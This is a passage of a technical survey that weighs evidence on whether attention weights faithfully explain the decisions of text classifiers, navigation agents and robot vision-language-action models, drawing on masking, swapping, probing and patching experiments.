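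For the first condition, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets, which suggests that the encoder causes much of the mismatch.

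For the second condition, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and left everything else in the model unchanged. In many cases the prediction hardly moved, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for the most different weights that kept the prediction almost the same:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left|\hat{y}_y(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}_y(\alpha)\right| \le 0.01$$

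Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights, $\tilde{\alpha}$ is the new one, and $\hat{y}_y$ is the predicted probability of category $y$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.69 if they don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original was close to 0.69. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the new one highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

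Moving the attention did change the prediction in one exception, hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words determine the diagnosis in these notes. If so, attention over an instruction probably affects the action more at a junction, where only "left" indicates which way to go, than in a corridor, where several words point to moving forward.

### The reply

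Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but disputed the second argument. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, and never showed that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that one prediction can have several valid explanations, which is particularly likely when a classifier reduces a 179-word review to one number.

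Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest sets all attention weights equal and retrains the model. On two news datasets this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by less than one point, and they dropped both from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On film reviews F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879, so they kept that dataset. The accuracy of Mei and colleagues' navigation agent fell by about two points in the same test, so by this standard its attention is only just worth examining.

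Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much the attention weights vary when nobody tries to change them, by retraining each model from eight random starting points. The weights were similar each time on short sentences from film reviews, but varied a lot on hospital notes of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

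They also trained a full adversarial model to match the original's predictions on all texts while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, and its attention diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum. Overall, though, changing the weights this much reduced accuracy more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

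The remaining test is whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed these weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context, then trained that model to classify the texts. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
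| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best or nearly best on all four datasets, so they aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. On full reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original model, but its weights worked less well than equal weights.

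This shows that the original weights tend to mark words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model's predictions depended on those words, as faithfulness requires. The adversary also shows that two models can be equally accurate and have very different maps, so a model's accuracy is a weaker reason to trust its map. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, but maintain that attention can still provide a plausible one.

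### Deleting the highlighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested influence more directly by setting an item's attention weight to zero, rescaling the others to add up to 1, and checking whether the predicted category changed. In models that weight the sentences of a document, they compared zeroing the highest weight with zeroing a random one. In 8–12% of documents, depending on the dataset, only zeroing the highest weight changed the category. It was much rarer for only the random choice to change it. In 84–90% of documents neither did, perhaps often because several sentences supported the same category.

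They then deleted items in order of attention weight until the model's predicted category changed. This took fewer deletions than a random order, but ordering by gradient usually took fewer still. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order beat the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Learned weights contain information about which words are useful, and a high weight makes it more likely that a word influenced the prediction. But an attention map can't establish why a model made a particular prediction, because quite different weights may produce the same prediction.

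The same test is harder to interpret for robot arms than for navigation agents. A navigation agent chooses from a few actions, so a changed decision is easy to recognize. A robot arm outputs continuous movements, and deleting almost any word will change them slightly. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a different action, such as reaching for another object.

Tests that include transformers also find that the word with the highest attention often has little influence. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, placed an attention layer on top of five encoders, one of them the transformer BERT. On average, deleting the word with the highest weight changed the prediction in 8.4% of texts with one type of attention and 5.4% with another. When they instead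 ranked words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient, deleting the top word changed the prediction in 11.7% and 8.2% of texts.

An item with high attention may even work against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the item with the most attention and checked whether the model became more confident in its original answer. It did in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news and 40% on questions about images. When they ranked items by attention times gradient instead, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supports an action or opposes it. In "turn right, not left", the word "left" may receive high attention and make a left turn less likely.

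### Small values

The model multiplies each word's attention weight by a value, so a word with a large weight but a small value contributes little. Suppose "carefully" has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while "left" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The map shows "carefully" nine times as dark as "left", but "carefully" contributes 0.09 and "left" contributes 0.5.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the contribution instead of the weight. For word $j$ at time $t$, value-weighted attention is

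$$c_{tj} = \left\| \alpha_{tj}\, f(x_j) \right\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $x_j$ is the word's vector as it enters the attention layer. The learned quantities $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, $W^O$ converts the result into the form that the next part of the network expects, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. If a layer has several heads, the method adds up a word's contributions from all of them before taking the length, so contributions that cancel out don't count.

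In BERT, the correction was largest for special tokens and punctuation. BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the token's transformed vector is short. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and within a head, vector length typically varied by about 22% around its average. The fiftyfold difference in the "carefully" example is therefore extreme for BERT. Common words tended to have shorter vectors, so a dark cell over "the" probably exaggerates its contribution.

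Kobayashi and colleagues also used the measure to match words in German–English translation. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program. Averaged over all layers, the rates for the two attention methods were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the weighting by value. Some VLA studies now report value-weighted shares, but anyone who maps a robot model's attention this way still has to justify the choice of layer.

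Value-weighted attention also uses only the length of each word's vector, which doesn't show the direction of the word's effect. It marks words as important even when their large contributions cancel out or when they push against the chosen action. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it was about as bad as raw attention at telling support from opposition.

A word with a small value can also matter by taking weight from other words. In the example, the contributions add up to 0.59. If an experimenter sets the value of "carefully" to zero and leaves the weights alone, the total drops to 0.5. If the experimenter deletes the word and rescales the weights, "left" gets a weight of 1 and the total rises to 5. "Carefully" itself adds only 0.09, but its presence reduces the contribution of "left" from 5 to 0.5. Value-weighted attention measures the first effect but not the second.

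### Similar values

Suppose every word in "turn left at the sofa" has a value of about 2 for turning left, because the encoder has spread the main message over the whole sentence. The attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum is about 2 whatever the weights are, and an experimenter can shuffle them without affecting the action. Value-weighted attention doesn't reveal this, because if all the values have the same length, the value-weighted map looks just like the original.

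Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found this pattern in recurrent text classifiers. They ran the final classification step on each word's encoded vector alone, as if that word had all the attention. In correctly classified texts from a two-category news dataset, a single word gave the correct category an average probability of 0.887. Many of these words can't have been informative by themselves. In one film-review example, most words gave nearly the same probability as the full sentence.

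They then added a penalty during training that keeps each encoded vector close to the original vector of its word. The average probability on the news articles fell to 0.615, near the 0.5 that would favor neither class. Shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while F1 with the learned weights fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. So the way a model encodes words can affect whether its attention weights matter, even if accuracy is almost the same.

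Adding layers, by contrast, made shuffling the weights matter less. Without the penalty, shuffling lowered performance by 3.9 points in a classifier with one recurrent layer, 0.3 with two and 0.1 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary, but the results give little reason to expect that weights will matter more in a deeper model. A large drop after shuffling shows that the weights matter, but it doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because the vector under "left" may represent more than that word.

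### Mixed encodings

The word "left" may receive high attention because its vector holds information about the rest of the sentence. It can also receive low attention and still determine the action if the encoder has copied its content into the vector for "turn".

Serrano and Smith varied how far information could travel between words. With a recurrent encoder covering the whole text, they often had to remove a large fraction of the words from the attention layer before the prediction changed. They had to remove fewer with an encoder that combined only nearby words, and far fewer with no encoder. In the model without an encoder, ranking words by attention worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient. Attention was therefore most informative in models whose columns represented single words. Chiang and colleagues found signs that information is similarly mixed between words in household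 agents.

In some recurrent classifiers, though, the mixing must be incomplete. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model saw each word without context and still benefited from the recurrent model's attention weights, so the positions with high weights must often have contained useful words.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by tracing attention back through the layers to the original words. Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the fraction of information that passes from one position to another. A transformer also carries each position's old vector forward and adds the attention output to it, so they give half the weight to this direct connection:

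$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

$W_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which connects each position to itself. Multiplying the tables sums the contributions of all paths from the last layer to the input.

Suppose a model has two layers and the instruction contains the words "turn" and "left". In the first layer, the position of "turn" gives 0.8 of its attention to "left" and 0.2 to itself, while "left" and the action token each attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token gives 0.9 of its attention to "turn" and 0.1 to "left". Including the direct connections halves these weights, so the action token takes 0.45 from the position of "turn" and 0.05 from that of "left". After the first layer, the position of "turn" consists of 0.6 "turn" and 0.4 "left". Rollout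 therefore gives "turn" 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and "left" 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23. The two words are nearly equal after tracing, although the last layer's map shows a ratio of nine to one.

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from the action token to each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the path to "turn" can carry 0.45. The two paths to "left" can carry 0.40 and 0.05, so both words score 0.45. The method calculates the flow to each word separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1.

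Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. The final layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The middle layers' raw weights had a slightly negative correlation.

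The improvement almost vanished on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared each method with gradients on this model, and the final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Tracing worked well on a small model trained for one grammatical task, which is weak support for using it on a VLA. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also points out that Abnar and Zuidema did not use benchmarks with importance labels independent of the model, and it left attention flow out of its own experiments because flow was too slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation needed for flow by 16.

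Both methods use only attention weights. They ignore the size and direction of the values and assume that information from different words mixes in proportion to the weights. Neither method tracks how the other parts of a transformer can change that information. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in models where tokens attend only to earlier ones, tracing is biased towards the beginning of the input. In OpenVLA the image patches come first, so an uncorrected rollout would tend to give the instruction too little weight.

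### Sink tokens

Even when no token is useful to an attention head at a given step, the head's weight must still go somewhere. In many models it goes to a token with a small value vector, such as BERT's separator. In language models this token, called a sink, is often the first one in the input. A sink usually has little effect on the output despite its large weight, because its value vector is small.

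Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, looked for this profile in the action expert of π0.5. They tested the model on five simulated kitchen tasks, such as closing a fridge, with 50 episodes per task. In every comparison, the normal and altered models had the same starting conditions and initial noise.

The start token, a marker at the beginning of the input, matched the first two parts. In 12 of the expert's 18 layers, it received more attention than all image tokens together, and more than all language tokens together. In the second layer, it received 78.0% of the attention, while language tokens received 11.2% and image tokens 1.2%. Its value vector there had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 6.19 for language tokens and 12.50 for image tokens. Counting the start token as text would overstate how much the model attends to its instruction, raising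 the language share in that layer from 11% to 89%.

But the start token did affect the output. When Zheng and colleagues set its value to zero in all layers but kept its attention weights, success rose from 107 to 140 of 250 episodes. In a second run, the gain was smaller, at 6 percentage points. When they instead replaced the token's value with one from a different observation, success stayed at 107. So the token seems to add a nearly constant amount, which changes the movements without giving the expert information about the current scene. They took the replacement values from the same task, so the test can't show whether the value depends on the instruction.

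A large weight on a sink can therefore have a large effect and still be uninformative. Sun and colleagues guess that the role marker "assistant", which received the most attention in one of their maps, is a sink. A small value vector would support that guess, but they would have to change the vector to learn whether the robot depends on it.

Zheng and colleagues also examined the first and last of the 50 action tokens in a chunk, which earlier work had described as sinks. Together, these two tokens received 5.4% of the attention that action tokens give to one another, only slightly more than the 4.0% they would have received from an equal split. Their value vectors had normal lengths, and each token added about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the average action token, so judged by value-weighted attention, they should matter more than most.

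The two tokens had little effect on the robot's success. Blocking attention to both or setting their values to zero changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing their values with those from another observation lowered it by 3 to 7 points, depending on the observation used. The same replacement on two tokens near the start of the chunk lowered it by 25 to 28 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again, so it executes both of the tokens near the start but never the last one. Still, a normal or even large contribution to an attention layer didn't guarantee a large effect on the task.

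The extra attention on the two end tokens came from their position. π0.5 encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, so the match between two tokens depends on their distance apart as well as their content. The extra attention disappeared when Zheng and colleagues removed the rotation in the first layer, and it moved to two tokens from the middle of the chunk when they gave those tokens the end positions. SmolVLA, a robot model whose action tokens attend only to earlier ones, showed no such concentration at the ends.

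An instruction word's position alone might darken its column in the attention map. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, but it is easy to check in a model that encodes positions by rotation. An experimenter can keep each word's query and key the same, change only its position, and see whether the dark cells stay with the words.

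## Which instruction words change the agent's actions when they are altered?

Researchers check an attention map against the agent's behavior by masking, replacing or swapping instruction words and recording what the agent does. Most of these experiments alter a whole class of words at once and count successful episodes, so they provide only a coarse check of the map.

### Masking words in route instructions

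*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested nine trained navigation agents. Six follow indoor routes from R2R or the English part of RxR, and three follow Manhattan routes from Touchdown, a dataset built on street-level photographs. In one condition, Zhu and colleagues masked all nouns, which they call object words, by replacing them with a placeholder. In another, they masked "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop".

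Masking any words removes information and makes the text unusual for the agent, so each condition had a control that masked the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives the change in success relative to the full instruction.

| Agent | Dataset | Object words masked | As many random words | Direction words masked | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | R2R | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
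| FAST | R2R | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | R2R | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT | R2R | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| VLN-HAMT | RxR | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| RCONCAT | Touchdown | −34% | −44% | −73% | −22% |
| ARC | Touchdown | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |
| VLN-Transformer | Touchdown | −6% | −15% | −45% | −8% |

Masking either object words or direction words hurt all six indoor agents more than the matching control did, so they depend on both. Object words seem to matter more, but they are also more common, with about six in an average R2R instruction compared with two direction words. For Hong and colleagues' Recurrent VLN-BERT, the loss is about 7% per direction word and less than 4% per object word. This comparison is rough because losses from several words don't simply add up, but it suggests that a faithful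 attention map of this agent should often be darkest on a word like "left".

The outdoor agents' success fell less when object words were masked than when random words were. Zhu and colleagues infer that these agents don't take object words fully into account. The random-word control exaggerates this, because it masks about a sixth of all words, including about a sixth of the direction words, on which the outdoor agents depend heavily, while object masking leaves every direction word in place. RCONCAT and ARC also lost about a third of their success without object words, so they can't have been ignoring those words completely.

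Zhu and colleagues also replaced object words with random ones, so that "hallway" might become "portrait". The transformer agents did worse with wrong object words than with masked ones, which suggests that the agents' actions depend on what these words mean.

A noun can influence the route even if the agent doesn't match it to anything it sees. When Zhu and colleagues blotted out the mentioned objects in the camera images instead of the text, the indoor agents' success rates fell by only 5–24%. Blotting out the same number of random objects lowered them by 3–20%, almost as much. So a change in action after deleting "sofa" doesn't show that the agent has tied the word to the sofa. Zhu and colleagues call the difference between text and images "unbalanced attention", but they measured success rates, not attention weights.

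### Masking in training as well

Schumann and Riezler (2022), in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, found that masking direction words on Touchdown did less harm than in the earlier study, where ARC lost 90% of its success. They masked words in training as well as in testing. Their agent completed almost as many routes without object words as with them. Without direction words, it completed significantly fewer but still did well.

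The two studies measure different quantities. Let $S(\theta, X)$ be the success of a model $\theta$ on instructions $X$, and let $X_{-w}$ be the same instructions with one class of words masked. If $\theta$ learned from full instructions and $\theta_{-w}$ from masked ones, then

$$\text{Zhu: } S(\theta, X) - S(\theta, X_{-w}), \qquad \text{Schumann and Riezler: } S(\theta, X) - S(\theta_{-w}, X_{-w}).$$

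The first difference measures how much an existing agent relies on the words. But the agent was not trained on text with gaps, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing words. The random control corrects for this only if all gaps disrupt the agent equally, and they may not. For instance, ARC has a separate component that decides when to stop, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that losing the word "stop" may have affected it especially strongly.

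The second difference measures whether anything else can replace the words. An agent that never sees "left" in training can learn to work out the turn from other clues. Schumann and Riezler believe their agent used redundancies in the instructions and the context around the masked words. The street layout may help too, since some junctions allow only one turn. Schumann and Riezler also used an agent of their own design, so some of the disagreement may come from the agent rather than the method.

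The relevant test of an attention map is to change words at test time, because the map belongs to the agent that learned from full instructions, and retraining produces a different agent with a different map. Schumann and Riezler conclude that their model mostly ignores object words, but their retraining experiment shows only that a model can do without them. The original model might still change its route if someone masked "church" at test time.

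When they removed their agent's attention over the text, the share of completed routes in familiar areas fell from 29.1% to 10.4%. So an agent can depend on its attention over the text and still learn to work without a whole class of words.

### Swapping "left" and "right"

Swapping one word for another avoids giving the agent unfamiliar text. "Turn right at the piano" is as normal a sentence as "turn left at the piano", and an agent that follows the changed instruction should end up somewhere else.

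Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, swapped the two words in R2R instructions for unfamiliar buildings. They tested Hong and colleagues' agent, which chooses one step at a time, and two other models, VLN-BERT and AirBert, which receive up to 30 complete candidate routes and pick the one that best matches the instruction. VLN-BERT is a different model from Hong and colleagues' agent, despite the name. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

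| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Nouns masked | 43.7 | 49.9 | 43.9 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.1 | 66.0 | 46.7 |

The swap made no real difference to the route-ranking models. Hahn and colleagues suspect that such a model only has to match the nouns to the objects along each complete route. If one candidate passes a piano and the others don't, the model doesn't need the direction of the turn. Even with every word masked, VLN-BERT picked a successful route in 30.2% of episodes. Extra training on route order and on predicting masked spatial words made it somewhat more responsive, but the swap still lowered its score by only 3.2 points.

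Swapping "left" and "right" lowered Recurrent VLN-BERT's success rate by 16 points, while masking them lowered it by 8. Masking should have caused the larger drop if odd text were the main problem, so this agent does use the meaning of the two words. But it still reached the original goal about three quarters as often after the swap as before, and an agent that always followed the swapped words would seldom get there. In many episodes, other words or the building itself must have influenced the agent more than "left" and "right" did.

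### Robot arms that reach for the old object

For a robot arm, the natural counterpart of the swap is to replace the name of an object. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using LIBERO-Object, a suite in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Each of the ten scenes contains six items. An instruction to pick up the ketchup might be changed to one to pick up the milk, which is also within reach.

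They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn both to act and to predict how the scene will change. All four went for the original item in most trials, from 86.5% for π0.5 to 98.3% for FastWAM. The models went for the newly named item in 0.5% to 13.0% of trials. With real robots in six scenes, π0.5 went for the original item in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

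Each scene probably always came with the same task in training, so the policies could ignore the noun. The models' normal success rates on this suite, between 98.2% and 100%, do not show this.

The policies did respond to words in other ways. Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a cloud next to a lamp, and measured how often the robot still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals and the scene probably provides fewer clues to the task, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. These drops show that the text affects the policy, but not necessarily that the policy follows instructions, because a random sentence may just disrupt it.

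They also replaced only the nouns, again with random ones. This only lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object to 96.6%, but the number is less informative than it looks because the program replaced only words on a list of 45 household nouns. The list includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing", so in five of the ten tasks the item's name did not change. Naming another item on the table is a much better test because it always changes the request to one the robot can carry out.

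### Reading the new target inside the model

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the new name was lost somewhere inside the policy. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. For a vector $x$, it computes a score $w_c \cdot x + b_c$ for each answer $c$ and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe is accurate on examples it hasn't seen, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form.

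Here $x$ was the average of the vectors at the instruction's word positions, and the probe predicted the requested item from it. Its accuracy was almost perfect in both VLAs, before and after their training on the robot tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the new target but seldom act on it.

The first half of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Within a scene, the instructions differ only in the item's name, and the probe uses the vectors at the positions of those words. The probe would fail only if the policy erased the name, so its success shows that the policy keeps the name, but not that it has connected "milk" to the carton on the table.

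Probing the image is a more demanding test. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell from the vector of a single image patch whether the patch belongs to the requested object. The same patch can be a target under one instruction and not under another, so the image alone can't give the answer. In a world-action model that mostly ignored changed instructions, the probes averaged 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. After Ji and colleagues trained the model further on scenes that pair one starting image with several instructions, the probe average rose to 77.5%, and the model's success on new scenes of this kind rose from 11.1% to 47.8%. Before this training, then, the image patches contained very little information about the target that a linear probe could read.

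Ji and colleagues also tested whether that little could control the robot. They compared two objects, A and B, in the same scene under two instructions. If $x_{A|B}$ is the vector of A's patches when the instruction names B, then

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_{A|A} - x_{B|A}) - (x_{A|B} - x_{B|B})\right]$$

is the part of the difference between the objects that reverses when the instruction changes. In one layer of the model OpenWAM, this part had a length of 3.4, and the part that stayed the same, which includes the objects' different appearance, had a length of 26.1. When they added 32 times $I$ to the patches of the requested object, success on picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, without any retraining.

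So the later layers can act on this signal if it is strong enough, and Ji and colleagues argue that a learned preference for the usual object normally outweighs it. However, the experimenters also help the model by adding the signal only in the right place, which requires them to know which patches show the requested object and gives the model that information.

### Instruction shares and a heatmap that didn't move

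Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the instruction contributes to the action expert's attention. Their measure extends value-weighted attention to the whole network. For action token $i$ and input token $j$, they add up the weighted value vectors from all heads and layers to get $e_{ij}$, and compute the share

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_{j'} \lVert e_{ij'} \rVert}.$$

The instruction's share is the sum of the shares of all instruction tokens. Jiang and colleagues call it weak relative to the shares of the images or the robot's own state, and give this as part of the reason the policies don't follow changed instructions. Their own word tests provide a check on how well the share predicts whether the policies follow instructions.

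| Model and setting | Instruction's share | Trials in which the robot went for the newly named item |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 18.5–23.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 13.5% | 4.2% |

In simulation, the model in which the instruction has the larger share obeys more often, but on real robots the model with the smaller share does. The instruction's share in π0.5 is also much smaller on the real robot than in simulation, although the model obeys almost as often. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the share in π0.5 is only about 1.7%, yet random nouns lowered its success from 72.8% to 60.3%. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the share is at least 25.6%, random nouns had no effect (98.8% and 99.0%). The shares were therefore often a poor guide to where words matter, but these settings differ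 in many ways, including the training data, so the comparison can't show that the share is meaningless.

The instruction's share also isn't corrected for the number of tokens. If the total were divided equally among tokens, a short instruction might well get less than a quarter, so its share isn't obviously small.

Jiang and colleagues show only one example of word-to-image attention, from π0.5. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the target words stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it under both instructions. An observer could have seen from the heatmap that the model had not connected the new words to the right bottle, which an action-to-word map couldn't have shown. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the misplaced attention caused the wrong grasp.

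### Locating the effect by patching

Word tests treat the policy as a closed box. Wulff and Cangelosi combined them with activation patching, which locates the layers where a changed word takes effect. The method needs three runs with the same images:

1. Run the model on the original instruction and store the output of the attention block in every layer of the action expert.
2. Run it on the altered instruction and record the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the recorded demonstration.
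3. Run it on the altered instruction again, but overwrite the attention output of one layer with the stored original, and record the new loss.

The effect of layer $\ell$ is the change in loss between the last two runs:

$$E_\ell = \mathcal{L}(\text{altered, with layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{altered}).$$

In a hypothetical example, the loss is 0.10 for the original instruction and 0.50 for the altered one. If restoring layer 5 lowers the loss to 0.20, the effect is −0.30, so the layer accounts for three quarters of the 0.40 increase. If restoring layer 12 leaves the loss at 0.50, the altered word has no effect through that layer's attention.

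Every layer needs its own third run, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from the first two runs and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients:

$$E_\ell \approx (a_\ell^{\text{original}} - a_\ell^{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_\ell}\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the layer's attention output, and the gradient comes from the altered run. The shortcut assumes the loss changes linearly with the activations. If an activation is 1 in the altered run and 3 in the original, and the slope at 1 is −0.01, the estimate is −0.02. If the loss is almost flat around 1 but falls steeply after 2, the true effect may be −0.30.

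By this estimate, reversing direction words had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, considerably larger than changing object names. The direction test covers only instructions with a direction word, such as "the left plate". In those scenes, the word may be all that distinguishes two similar objects, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models are better at directions in general.

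The other changes affected the two models differently. π0.5 reacted slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, and GR00T N1.7 more to changed nouns. In GR00T N1.7, however, replacing the noun with the name of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. A model that used the noun to find the object should react far more to the absent object's name. GR00T N1.7's similar reactions agree with Jiang and colleagues' observation that it almost never went for the newly named item.

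Wulff and Cangelosi then checked the shortcut against real activation patching on a selection of layers. In GR00T N1.7 the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is practically none. The shortcut generally underestimated the effects in π0.5, and for direction words it also got the sign wrong, predicting the largest positive effect of any change where activation patching found a negative one. By the formula, a negative effect is what one would expect if the original word helps, since restoring it lowers the loss. (Wulff and Cangelosi interpret negative values in the late layers the opposite way, so the sizes of their effects are easier to interpret than the signs.)

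The failure in π0.5 suggests that gradients can be an unreliable check on attention maps. The gradient version of the BAS also measures only the slope at one point. If a policy responds to its words as unevenly as π0.5 does, its attention and gradients may disagree because the gradients are a poor measure of each word's effect.

### Attention and erased words in the same agent

The studies described so far altered words, measured attention, or did both without comparing the two. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether the words with the most attention are the ones that matter. It used EnvDrop and Recurrent VLN-BERT, the agent whose averaged map shows a dark band moving from the first words to the last.

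Erasing a word partway through a route may have no effect because the agent has already stored its content. For example, erasing "living" from "go to the living room" at the second step is too late if the agent stored it at the first. Chen and colleagues therefore erased the words from the start, forced the agent along its original route up to the step being tested, and checked whether it still chose the same direction there. On R2R they erased four words at a time, because people had marked an average of four words as relevant to each step.

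The table shows how often the agent's decision changed in unfamiliar buildings for each method Chen and colleagues used to pick the four words. The last method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank instruction to the real one, so it doesn't depend on the gradient at a single point.

| Words picked by | Recurrent VLN-BERT | EnvDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.7% | 21.3% |
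| Value-weighted attention | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 36.3% | 25.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 49.4% |

So four other words often influenced the agent more than the four darkest on the map. Weighting attention by value helped only a little. On RxR, where about 26 words were erased from a much longer instruction, attention again did worse than integrated gradients, by 47.2% to 73.4% for Recurrent VLN-BERT.

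Altering the words that people had marked changed 36.7% of Recurrent VLN-BERT's decisions, measured on a slightly different set of steps. People who guessed the important words from the route therefore did better than the attention map, but much worse than integrated gradients, which reached 49.1% on the same steps as the human choices. A map that matched human judgment perfectly would therefore still miss many of the words this agent depends on.

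Chen and colleagues conclude that attention maps don't faithfully explain either agent. Their results support this as far as the ranking of methods goes, but the study didn't include a baseline that erased four random words, so we can't tell how much better than chance 28.7% is.

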